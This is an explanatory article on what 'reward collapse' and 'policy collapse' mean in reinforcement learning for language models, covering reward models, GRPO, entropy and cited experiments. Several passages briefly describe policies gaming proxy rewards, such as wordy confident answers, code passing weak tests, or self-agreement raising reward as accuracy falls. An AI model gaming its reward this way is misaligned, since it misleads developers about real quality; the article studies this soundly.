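# What "reward collapse" and "policy collapse" mean in research on training language models

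## How language models are trained on rewards, and what can collapse

"Reward collapse" and "policy collapse" are labels for several different failures in training large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Neither label has a standard definition. Both refer to failures in the stage after pretraining. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to prompts, a scoring procedure gives each response a number called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, and treat it as a probability distribution over the possible responses to a prompt.

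Rewards come from two main sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second neural network, the reward model, on people's preferences, and its score serves as the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from an automatic check of the answer instead.

### From rankings to scores

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes RLHF in three steps. First, contractors wrote examples of good responses, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. Labelers then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to adjust the fine-tuned model so that its responses scored higher on the reward model.

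The reward model starts out as the fine-tuned language model without its final layer, and it outputs a single number $r(x,y)$ for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. Nobody tells it what that number should be. A ranking contains only wins and losses: four responses yield 6 pairs, nine yield 36, and each pair has a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. To get from pairs to numbers, developers use a statistical model of contests, the Bradley-Terry model, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives step by step. It makes the probability of a preference depend on the gap between two scores:

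$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded preferences most probable, which amounts to minimising the pairwise ranking loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

averaged over the pairs. If the two responses have equal scores, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response scores 2 points higher, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13.

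The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves it unchanged. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and the InstructGPT team shifted theirs so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero. The strength of a preference isn't recorded either. A labeler who finds one answer slightly clearer than another and a labeler who rejects a dangerous falsehood both contribute only which response they preferred.

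### Raising the score without drifting too far

In the last step, the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm subtracts a baseline, which is roughly the policy's expected score on that prompt. The difference is called the advantage. The algorithm raises the probability of the response's tokens if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which estimates the baseline with another network and limits the size of each update by clipping. With clipping, once a token's probability has moved by a set fraction, say 20%, in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further does not improve the objective.

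Developers want responses that people find useful and true, but training maximises one network's estimate of what labelers would prefer. The network's score is therefore a proxy reward, which stands in for the true quality of a response. InstructGPT's reward models were imperfect proxies even before the policy was trained to raise their scores. They predicted the choices of labelers from the groups that had trained them 72.4% of the time, and those of other labelers 69.6% of the time. The labelers agreed with one another in about 73% to 77% of cases, so much of the error comes from differences in their preferences, which a better network would not remove.

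Lambert distinguishes this problem from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones by the same measure. Here, a policy can get better at earning the proxy reward on new prompts too, even as that reward becomes a worse measure of what users want. One of Lambert's examples is wordy, confident answers that score well without helping anybody.

The standard restraint is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the fine-tuned model from the first step. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy $\pi_\theta$ has moved from the reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

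$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the policy puts probability where the reference model put little. In the form that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives, training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\,r(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\,\big],$$

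where $\beta$ sets the price of drift. In practice the algorithm estimates the penalty token by token, from the difference between two log-probabilities. Suppose the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.05 and the policy now gives it 0.5. The logarithm of that tenfold rise is 2.30, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the token costs 0.23 points of reward. The reward model's own score arrives once, at the end of the response. With $\beta$ at zero the policy is free to go wherever the reward model's errors lead it. A high $\beta$ keeps it close to where it began, and it learns little.

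### Replacing the reward model with a check

*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name RLVR for a small change to this objective, which keeps the KL penalty but replaces the reward model with a verification function $v(x,y)$. In the common binary case, the function returns 1 if the final answer matches a reference answer and 0 otherwise. The method suits any field where answers can be checked automatically with little compute, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists symbolic mathematics, formal proofs, unit tests for code, database lookups and games. Training can no longer exploit the errors of a learned reward model, but the check is still a proxy, though a tighter one. A program can pass weak tests and still be wrong, and a solution can reach the right number by bad reasoning.

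Much of the work on collapse in RLVR concerns one algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO does away with PPO's extra network. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ responses, 64 in the DeepSeekMath experiments, and the group supplies its own baseline. The advantage of response $i$ is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group standard deviation:

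$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If only one of four responses is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and their mean is 0.25. The squared deviations add up to 0.75, and dividing by four and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.433. The correct response gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 = 1.73$ and each wrong one gets $-0.25/0.433 = -0.58$. Training then makes every token of the correct response more likely and every token of the other three less likely, regardless of what each token contributed. Some programs divide the sum of squares by $G-1$ instead of $G$, which makes the standard deviation 0.5 and the advantages 1.5 and $-0.5$. *DeepSeekMath* does not specify which divisor it uses, and *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice among the factors that affect the estimate.

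Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the rewards from the advantages. Rewards of 0.01, 0, 0, 0 give the same advantages as 1, 0, 0, 0, so a trivial difference in reward can drive an update as strongly as the difference between right and wrong. The division also magnifies rare events. One correct response in a group of 64 gets an advantage of 7.9. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this as a bias tied to the difficulty of the prompt, since very easy and very hard prompts have small standard deviations, and notes that a variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the denominator. In the example of four responses, the advantages are then 0.75 and $-0.25$.

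If all the responses in a group earn the same reward, whether they are all right or all wrong, every numerator is zero. A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero, so all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the reward on that prompt.

InstructGPT subtracted the KL penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO adds it to the loss separately, so a plotted "reward" may include the penalty in one project and leave it out in another. Some researchers omit the penalty altogether. Zhang, Cheng and Chu (2026), in *Diagnosing Unsupervised RL for Compressing Mathematical Reasoning*, removed it from all their runs to observe how the policy changes and fails without a reference model constraining it.

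### Entropy, or how spread out the policy is

Reward measures how well the policy scores. A separate quantity, entropy, measures how evenly it spreads its probability. For a next-token distribution that gives token $j$ the probability $p_j$, the entropy is

$$H(p) = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j.$$

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. Four equally likely tokens have an entropy of $\log 4 = 1.39$ nats. If the probabilities are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the first token contributes 0.03 and the other three together contribute 0.14, for a total of 0.17 nats. If one token is certain, the entropy is zero. Raising $e$ to the entropy gives the effective number of choices, which is 4 for the even distribution and about 1.2 for the lopsided one.

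Researchers usually report entropy as an average over all the tokens of many sampled responses, as *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) does. This average tends to be low even in a working model, because grammar and context make most tokens predictable. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a failed run in which the average fell from 0.42 to 0.03 nats in 30 steps, or from about one and a half effective choices per token to almost exactly one.

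Entropy can fall because a policy has learned the right answer or because it has come to favor one of several good answers. Suppose the four options above are complete answers to an arithmetic problem, and only one is right. A policy that moves from the even distribution to 97% on the right answer has lost 1.22 nats of entropy and learned to solve the problem. If all four options are instead valid proofs of the same theorem, the same shift loses the same amount of entropy, but the policy now rarely produces the other three proofs and is no more likely to be correct. Token entropy alone cannot separate these two cases. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) bases its definition of collapse on the difference between them, measuring variety only among responses that are correct and soundly reasoned, so that moving probability from wrong answers to right ones does not count as a loss.

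### What can collapse

Training on rewards therefore involves several things that can fail separately, and training a new model on text that an older model wrote adds another.

| What can collapse | Where to look | Descriptive name |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model's scores | The spread of scores across responses, compared between prompts | Prompt-independent reward distribution |
| The reward earned in training | Average reward at each training step, and its spread within each group | Reward drop, when the average falls and stays down |
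| The link between proxy reward and quality | The proxy reward set beside human judgements or an independent test | Over-optimisation |
| The variety of the policy's output | Token entropy, and the number of distinct good responses | Entropy collapse for the tokens, mode collapse for the responses |
| The data passed between generations of models | Successive models, each trained on output from earlier ones | Model collapse |

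The reward model's scores can go wrong before any policy is trained on them. This can't happen in RLVR with a fixed check, because there is no reward model. Over-optimisation doesn't show in the reward curve, which keeps rising, so detecting it requires a second, independent measurement. Model collapse develops across successive models.

Papers use each of the two labels for failures in more than one of these rows. *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models* (Song, Cai and colleagues, 2023) uses "reward collapse" for a reward model that gives every prompt's responses the same distribution of scores. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (YSS, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a sharp, lasting fall in the reward a policy earns, and *RAGEN-2* (2026) uses it for cases where rewards stop varying among responses to the same prompt. The meaning of "policy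 collapse" also varies. Zhang and colleagues use it for a loss of accuracy after a temporary gain. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) applies it to policies that earn reward by agreeing with their own majority vote. Their reward rises as their accuracy falls, often until they give one answer to every problem. The similar term "policy entropy collapse", in the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), refers to lost variety. "Model collapse" is the most settled of these terms, but *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) uses it for a single policy that converges on a single answer.

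## Reward models that give every prompt the same spread of scores

Song and colleagues, in work presented at a 2023 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, found that a reward model trained for long enough on rankings gives every prompt the same spread of scores. They called this reward collapse. Given eight short stories about a best friend and eight answers to a question about the capital of New Zealand, the model gives the best story the same score as the best answer, the second-best story the same score as the second-best answer, and so on. A good reward model should spread the two sets of scores differently. Stories can be anything from dull to excellent, so their scores should cover a continuous range, while answers about the capital are right or wrong, so their scores should be high or low with little in between.

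The reward model's scores no longer show how much better one response is than the next. The usual test of a reward model, the share of pairs it ranks as people did, can't detect this problem because the order of the responses stays correct.

### Why the prompt drops out

Suppose each prompt comes with $n$ responses ranked from best to worst, and let $r_i$ be the score of the response in place $i$. Training looks for the scores that maximise

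$$\sum_{\text{prompts}}\;\sum_{i<j} U(r_i - r_j),$$

where $U$, the utility, is an increasing function of the gap between two scores. The pairwise ranking loss used for InstructGPT corresponds to $U(x)=\log\sigma(x)$, with the sign reversed because this sum is to be made large.

Now add two assumptions. Every score lies between 0 and 1, and the network is flexible enough to give each prompt's responses whatever scores make their part of the sum largest, without disturbing the scores for any other prompt. Statisticians call training to that point interpolation. The sum then splits into a separate problem for each prompt:

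$$\max_{1\,\ge\, r_1\,\ge\,\cdots\,\ge\, r_n\,\ge\, 0}\;\sum_{i<j} U(r_i-r_j).$$

This problem depends on $n$ and $U$ but not on the prompt or the responses, so every prompt with $n$ responses has the same solution, whether it asks for a story or the name of a capital city.

With two responses, the sum has one term, $U(r_1-r_2)$. Any increasing $U$ is largest when the gap is widest, so the scores are always 1 and 0. With four responses, the best still gets 1 and the worst 0, but the choice of $U$ starts to affect the middle two scores.

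If $U(x)=x$, the six gaps add up to $3r_1+r_2-r_3-3r_4$. The second response has a positive coefficient and rises to 1, and the third has a negative one and falls to 0. If $U(x)=\log x$, a gap of zero would make the sum minus infinity, so the scores have to stay apart. By symmetry, the middle scores are $a$ and $1-a$, and the sum becomes

$$2\log a+2\log(1-a)+\log(2a-1).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $5a^2-5a+1=0$, whose larger root is $a=0.72$. The same steps with $U(x)=-1/x$, which penalises small gaps more heavily, give $a=0.68$.

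The log-sigmoid's slope is 0.50 at a gap of zero and falls to 0.27 at a gap of one. Raising the second response's score widens its gaps to the two responses below, which adds at least $2\times0.27=0.54$ to the sum per unit of score. It also narrows the gap to the one response above, which subtracts at most 0.50 per unit. The increase is always larger than the decrease, so the second response's score rises to 1 and, by symmetry, the third's falls to 0.

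| Utility $U(x)$ | Scores of four ranked responses | Distribution of scores when $n$ is very large |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1, 1, 0, 0 | Half at 0, half at 1 |
| $\log\sigma(x)$ | 1, 1, 0, 0 | At least 35% at each end |
| $\log x$ | 1, 0.72, 0.28, 0 | Beta(½, ½), denser towards the ends |
| $-1/x$ | 1, 0.68, 0.32, 0 | Uniform |

The developers' choice of $U$ also determines how strongly policy training reinforces the second-best response, regardless of that response's quality. Suppose a policy writes four responses that receive the scores in the table, and GRPO converts those scores into advantages. With scores of 1, 1, 0, 0, the second-best response gets an advantage of 1.00, the same as the best. With scores of 1, 0.72, 0.28, 0, it gets 0.58, while the best gets 1.29.

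### Many responses per prompt

As the number of responses grows, their scores settle into a fixed distribution. Song and colleagues derive this distribution exactly for several utilities. The results are symmetric Beta distributions on the interval from 0 to 1, with density proportional to $x^{a-1}(1-x)^{a-1}$. The density is flat when $a=1$ and highest near 0 and 1 when $a$ is below 1.

- For $U(x)=x^{\gamma}$ with $0<\gamma<1$, the limit has $a=(1-\gamma)/2$.
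- For $U(x)=\log x$, it has $a=1/2$.
- For $U(x)=-x^{-\gamma}$ with $0<\gamma\le 1$, it has $a=(1+\gamma)/2$.

The more heavily a utility function penalizes small gaps between scores, the more evenly the scores spread. About 20% of responses score above 0.9 under $\log x$, compared with 10% under $-1/x$.

None of these limits puts a positive share of responses at exactly 0 or 1. A separate theorem covers utilities with a finite slope at zero, such as the log-sigmoid. The response in place $i$ has $n-i$ responses below it and $i-1$ above. Raising its score gains utility at a rate of at least $(n-i)\,U'(1)$ from comparisons with the lower responses and loses utility at a rate of at most $(i-1)\,U'(0)$ from comparisons with the higher ones. Its optimal score is therefore 1 whenever the first of these bounds is larger. With $\kappa=U'(1)/U'(0)$, a share of at least $\kappa/(1+\kappa)$ of all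 responses ends up at exactly 1, and an equal share at exactly 0. For the log-sigmoid, $\kappa$ is 0.54 and the share is at least 35%. With eight responses, the optimal scores are 1, 1, 1, 0.76, 0.24, 0, 0 and 0, so the reward model gives the best three responses to any prompt the same score.

### The experiments

To check the theory, Song and colleagues made up a reward, the response's word count, so that they would know its true value. They trained DeBERTa V3, a small language model from Microsoft, on 8,192 questions with eight responses each, and kept 16 more questions for testing. Responses to open-ended prompts had lengths spread over the whole range, while responses to polarised prompts were either short or long.

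With one utility function for all prompts, the two kinds of prompt ended up with the same distribution of scores. The difference between them was visible in the length of the responses, which a network can easily detect, but training only on the order of the responses removed it from the scores. With a separate utility function for each kind, the distributions differed.

A word count is very different from a human judgement. The October 2025 revision of the paper adds a test on real text, using the open language model GPT-Neo-1.3B. The model trained for 10 epochs (passes through the data) on 128 prompts from the question-and-answer network StackExchange, with five responses to each. This gives only 1,280 pairs of responses, few enough for a network with 1.3 billion parameters to memorise. The test is therefore a fair one for the theorem, which is about networks that have fitted their data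 completely, but it is weak evidence about reward models in ordinary use. InstructGPT's reward model trained on about 33,000 prompts for a single epoch, because it quickly overfitted with more.

### Stopping early, or choosing a utility for each prompt

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the scores settle into the same spread for every prompt. Most developers already stop early to improve accuracy on new prompts. Knowing when to stop is hard. The spread at any point in training depends on the learning rate, the starting weights and the order of the data, and ranking accuracy on held-out pairs doesn't show whether that spread is right for a given prompt.

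Song and colleagues therefore propose a prompt-aware utility, in which the function $U$ varies with the prompt. An open-ended prompt could use $-1/x$, which spreads the scores evenly, and a prompt with right and wrong answers could use $x$, which pushes the scores to the ends of the range. The optimisation works as before, except that each kind of prompt now has its own solution.

A labeler, a developer or a separate classifier must decide which kind each prompt is, because the rankings don't contain that information. The remedy thus adds a human judgement about the prompt to make up for the missing judgements about the responses. This judgement is coarse, because all prompts that share a utility still share one spread of scores. The ranking also doesn't show how many of the answers are correct. Suppose that only one of four ranked answers names Wellington. With $U(x)=x$ the scores are still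 1, 1, 0, 0, so the best of the three wrong answers gets the top score. If all four name Wellington and differ only in their phrasing, the lower two still get 0.

A later paper, *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025), makes the same criticism of the Bradley-Terry loss in role-play dialogue, where the distance between a preferred and a rejected response varies from case to case. It lets the required gap between two scores vary with the example instead of fixing one function for a whole class of prompts.

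### How far the theorem reaches

The shape of the score distribution depends on the range allowed for the scores as well as on $U$. Most reward models output an unrestricted number, and with the log-sigmoid the sum then has no maximum, because widening the gaps always improves it a little. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes a penalty that keeps scores between −5 and 5, so that the settings for the reinforcement-learning stage don't need changing for each new reward model. If hard limits at those values replaced the penalty, an ordinary log-sigmoid loss would give four ranked responses scores of about 5, 1.7, −1.7 and −5. These are almost evenly spaced, whereas the same loss on the interval from 0 to 1 gives 1, 1, 0, 0. On a wide scale the smallest gap contributes nearly all of the remaining loss, so the optimum makes the gaps between neighbours almost equal. The solution is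 still identical for every prompt, but the polarised scores that the theory predicts for the standard loss are partly a result of using the unit interval.

The collapse theorem in the October 2025 revision includes an offset $c(x)$ that can shift all of a prompt's scores by the same amount. All prompts therefore have the same spacing between scores, but not necessarily the same level. The offset disappears when scores are on the unit interval, because the best response always scores 1 and the worst 0.

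The strongest assumption concerns the data. The derivation takes a single ranking per prompt and treats it as certain, but people disagree, and their disagreement carries information about distance. Suppose ten labelers compare the same two responses and seven prefer the first. With a gap of $g$ between the scores, the average loss is

$$-0.7\log\sigma(g)-0.3\log\sigma(-g),$$

which is lowest at $g=\log(0.7/0.3)=0.85$. If nine of the ten prefer the first response, the best gap is 2.20. Only a unanimous panel pushes it towards infinity. With repeated judgements, then, the ordinary ranking loss does recover how clear a preference is, and different prompts get different spreads. Interpolation on single judgements discards this information, because the network fits each labeler's choice as if no one could have chosen otherwise. A network that stops short of memorising the data can partly recover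 it by averaging over similar comparisons.

If score gaps do carry this information, they should be calibrated, meaning that among pairs where the gap implies a 70% preference, people should choose the higher-scoring response about 70% of the time. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) tests the Bradley-Terry reward models on the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, a public benchmark where the task is to pick the best of four responses. The paper leaves out the Ties category, whose prompts have several correct answers and don't fit a test with a single winner. This category is the most relevant to reward collapse because a good model should score several answers there almost equally.

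### Levels that differ between prompts

The offset $c(x)$ is a weakness of ranking losses even without collapse. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, point out that the offset can differ freely from one prompt to the next, so a score of 3 on one prompt and 3 on another need not mean the same thing. They fix a reference response $y^{\text{ref}}$ for each prompt and train the policy on

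$$u(x,y)=\log\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y^{\text{ref}})\big).$$

The offset cancels, and the transformed reward flattens once a response is clearly better than the reference. If two responses would beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time, and the KL penalty's weight is 1, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the better one over the other by about 10, while training on transformed scores multiplies them by 1.01. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each prompt from the starting policy and set the reference at their estimated 85th percentile. This makes the scale depend on the prompt without anyone having to classify the prompt. But the transformation can't recover how far apart two responses should be if the reward model never learned it, because it only rescales that model's scores.

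Reinforcement learning methods that compare responses to the same prompt, such as GRPO, remove the offset when they subtract the group mean. Offsets matter when developers choose among responses to different prompts, for instance to keep the best 30% of a large pool as training data. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measures how well reward models do this on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated the helpfulness of responses from 0 to 4. The sets selected using six released reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, against 2.83 for a random choice. The researchers then subtracted from each score the average score for a separate batch of responses to the same prompt. This preserved every ranking within a prompt but lowered the average rating of the selected sets by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The level of the raw scores was therefore useful,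 even though a ranking loss does not constrain it.

Differences in average score between prompts are some evidence against literal collapse in released models. If every prompt had the same set of scores, every prompt would also have the same average, and none of the variation in scores would lie between prompts. On the HelpSteer dataset, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimate that the share of variation between prompts is 0.45 to 0.65 for eighteen released models, compared with 0.26 for human ratings. The spacing of scores within a prompt could still be too uniform, which their measure wouldn't show. Some of the differences in average score are also wrong. On the successor dataset HelpSteer2, human ratings have nearly the same average for every prompt (a share of −0.01), while the six main models have shares of 0.34 to 0.64.

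They also tested whether training on ratings could supply information that rankings leave out. A reward model's squared error on one prompt's responses splits into the error in the differences between responses and the error in their average. The researchers trained Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on 5,239 prompts with four rated responses each, in three versions: one with the correct average ratings, one with the averages shuffled between prompts, and one trained only on the error in the differences. For the larger model, the selected set was rated 0.12 points higher with the correct averages than without averages, and 0.11 points higher than with shuffled averages. But the version without averages ranked responses within a prompt slightly better, getting 76.1% of pairs right against 75.3%.

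Ratings are a more direct remedy than a prompt-aware utility because people judge the responses themselves, so nobody has to guess a suitable spread from the prompt. Consistent ratings take more effort to collect, however, and their practical benefit is unproven. *Poolwise* reports a preliminary comparison that found no difference in results between models fine-tuned on data selected with raw scores and those fine-tuned on data selected with centred scores.

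### Reward models that ignore the prompt

"Prompt-independent" could also describe a different fault, in which a model scores a response without regard to the question. Such a model would give "Wellington" the same score whether the question was about the capital of New Zealand or the capital of France. A collapsed reward model may use the prompt to rank Wellington above Auckland, but the scores it then assigns depend only on each response's place in the ranking.

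A second fault is that a reward model can prefer one response to another regardless of the prompt. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) took pairs of responses from the training data of a released reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, and rescored them under randomly chosen prompts. Most such prompts have nothing to do with either response, so the preference between the two should largely disappear, but the gaps between their scores stayed centred on their original values. The Bradley-Terry loss allows this because a dataset seldom contains the same pair of responses under two prompts, so a model can lower the loss just by learning that one piece of text is better than another.

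To separate the two influences, Mao and colleagues split each gap into a prompt-free part, which depends only on the responses, and a prompt-related part. The prompt-free gap $\Delta_{\text{free}}$ is the number that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\sigma\big(\Delta r(x)-\Delta_{\text{free}}\big)\big]=\tfrac12,$$

where $\Delta r(x)$ is the gap between the two responses under prompt $x$, and the average gives more weight to prompts that were likelier to produce those responses. If two equally weighted prompts give gaps of 4 and −2, the prompt-free gap is 1 and the prompt-related parts are 3 and −3. If both prompts give a gap of 3, all of it is prompt-free.

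Their training method computes this quantity for each batch, updates the reward model on pairs with a small prompt-free gap, and returns the others to the pool for later. In one test, they built a dataset in which people had preferred the longer response in 80% of pairs, which can teach a model to reward length. Average accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, rose from 50.6% with ordinary training to 55.8% with their method. In a test on 300,000 ordinary preference pairs, the accuracy of a reward model built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 72% to 82%.

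Mathematical reward models show a similar weakness. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025), a language model wrote up to 32 solutions to each problem, and a reward model ranked them before and after the input was altered. The paper reports that deleting the question changed the ranking less than the other alterations did. This may be partly legitimate, because a worked solution tends to restate much of its problem.

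The benchmark *RMGAP* (2026) pairs each of four responses in different styles with a prompt that asks for that style, so the best response changes with the prompt. A model that ignored the prompt would get exactly half of the comparisons right, because its ranking of any two responses would be right for one response's prompt and wrong for the other's. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, one of the stronger models tested, reached 70%, which suggests that such models use the prompt, but far from reliably. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to strengthen that use during training by adding a decoder that ties the model's preferences to what the prompt asks for.

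### Scores that barely differ

A reward model can also rank every response correctly but give them all nearly the same score. Reward collapse as Song and colleagues define it doesn't have this effect, because scores of 1, 1, 0, 0 have the largest possible variance for scores between 0 and 1. The size of the differences between scores matters because policy training gets its direction from them.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define reward variance as the variance of the reward model's scores over the responses that a given policy is likely to write. They prove that the time a policy needs to raise its expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

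$$\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}.$$

A thousandfold drop in variance therefore multiplies this minimum time by ten. When the likely responses all score about the same, the gradient is close to zero, and it stays small because the higher derivatives shrink too. The bound holds for both the true reward and the proxy, no matter how accurate the reward model is.

Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on its preferences with different mixtures of data, and made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. The sixth had perfect accuracy but a variance of only 0.11, while the other five had variances from 0.31 to 0.63 on the same normalised scale. The researchers then used each model to train a 2.8-billion-parameter policy. The perfectly accurate model raised the true reward much more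 slowly than the less accurate ones. Across the models, the gain in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.40 with accuracy. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

High variance alone doesn't make a reward model effective. In a second experiment with publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score but not the largest rise in the true reward, because it ranked responses badly. In the first experiment, a proxy that worked better than the true reward early in training could still level off sooner or get worse later, as the policy exploited the proxy's errors.

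Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. The same reward model may give widely different scores to one policy's responses and nearly identical scores to another's, if the second policy rarely writes the responses on which the scores differ. In the extreme case, every response that a policy samples for a prompt earns the same reward.

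## Training rewards that suddenly fall or stop varying

In its other common sense, "reward collapse" means that the average reward the policy earns in training falls and doesn't recover. The collapse is in the policy's performance, not in the reward model. In RLVR, it usually means the policy now fails problems it was solving a few dozen steps earlier. Training can also stall without a fall in reward, when the rewards stop varying.

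### How far and how fast the reward must fall

YSS and colleagues define collapse so that a program can detect it in a training log. A collapse occurs at step $t$ if the reward drops below half its value at $t$ within the next 50 gradient steps and then stays below that level for at least 10 steps in a row. For example, a policy that earns 0.6 at step 200 has collapsed if its reward falls below 0.3 by step 250 and stays there for 10 steps. The 10-step condition rules out a single bad batch. The 50-step limit rules out slow decline. A reward that shrinks by 1% a step loses 63% of its value over 100 steps but only about 40% over any 50, so it never meets the definition.

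The researchers trained two open models of about 4 billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Google's Gemma3-4B. Qwen's reward collapsed around step 160 on OTT-QA, a set of questions about tables and text, and around step 200 on the mathematics problems of NuminaMath. Gemma's collapsed around step 360 on NuminaMath and between steps 500 and 600 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. These runs can't be used to estimate how common collapse is, because for each pair of model and dataset the researchers picked a configuration that collapsed.

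All the configurations used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the KL penalty and lets a token's probability rise further in one round of updates than it can fall. Training made four updates on each batch of responses, so by the fourth the policy was learning from text generated by a slightly older version of itself.

### Entropy rises as the reward falls

In all four settings, the policy's entropy jumped as the reward fell. This is the opposite of entropy collapse, in which the policy becomes nearly deterministic. To find out which updates push entropy up, YSS and colleagues estimate the effect of each token separately. Let $p_s$ be the probability of the token that the policy sampled, $A$ its advantage, $\eta$ the learning rate, and $\rho_s$ the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the response. To first order, the entropy of that next-token distribution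 changes by

$$\widehat{\Delta H}=-\eta\,\rho_s A\Big(p_s u_s-\sum_j p_j^2\,u_j\Big),$$

where $u_j=H(p)+\log p_j$ is how far token $j$'s log-probability lies above the average for that distribution.

Suppose the next token has four candidates with probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and set $\eta$ and $\rho_s$ to 1. The estimate then gives these changes:

| Probability of the sampled token | Advantage of +1 | Advantage of −1 |
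|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.16 | +0.16 |
| 0.1 | +0.38 | −0.38 |

Entropy therefore grows when training rewards an unlikely token or penalises a likely one. The estimate treats each token separately, but in a real network all tokens share the same weights, so an update for one changes the others. Even so, the estimate's running total followed the measured entropy until collapse, with rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.95 across the four settings.

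To test whether these updates matter, the researchers discarded every token update whose estimate, excluding the learning rate, exceeded a threshold of 0.1 or 0.2. The reward then held up throughout the runs in all four settings. When they also discarded updates with estimates below −0.1, entropy rose sooner and the reward collapsed earlier than with no filter. Gemma on MATH-500, for example, collapsed after about 250 steps instead of 500. Because the stricter filter did worse despite removing more updates, the result suggests that the first filter did not help only by making the total update smaller.

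Developers can therefore prevent collapse in such runs by controlling entropy growth, though that growth may not be the original cause. Collapse may begin with stale responses or with small numerical differences between the software that generates text and the software that trains the model on it. Tighter clipping, the obvious remedy for stale responses, did not reliably make training more stable in the group's earlier work.

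The entropy estimate also helps explain why other remedies work in some settings and fail in others. One published method updates only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. On NuminaMath it kept Qwen's entropy low and prevented a complete collapse, but it only delayed the rise in Gemma's entropy, and Gemma's reward later declined. An earlier method by YSS and colleagues divides tokens into "peaks", for which $p_s$ exceeds $\sum_j p_j^2$, and "valleys", for which it doesn't. In the example above the sum is 0.52, so the likely token is a peak and the other three are valleys. The reward of a third model, SmolLM-3B, collapsed when it trained only on peaks, where the estimated entropy change was positive, and stayed stable when it trained only on valleys, where the estimated change was negative.

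### Entropy explosion without a fall in reward

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) call uncontrolled growth in entropy "entropy explosion" in *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, and their runs show that it can harm training without making the reward collapse. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with DAPO, which loosens the upper clipping limit so that unlikely tokens can gain more probability, with the aim of preventing entropy collapse. Entropy did not collapse, but it rose sharply between steps 10 and 80. After step 100 it stayed high and erratic, and accuracy on competition mathematics stopped improving.

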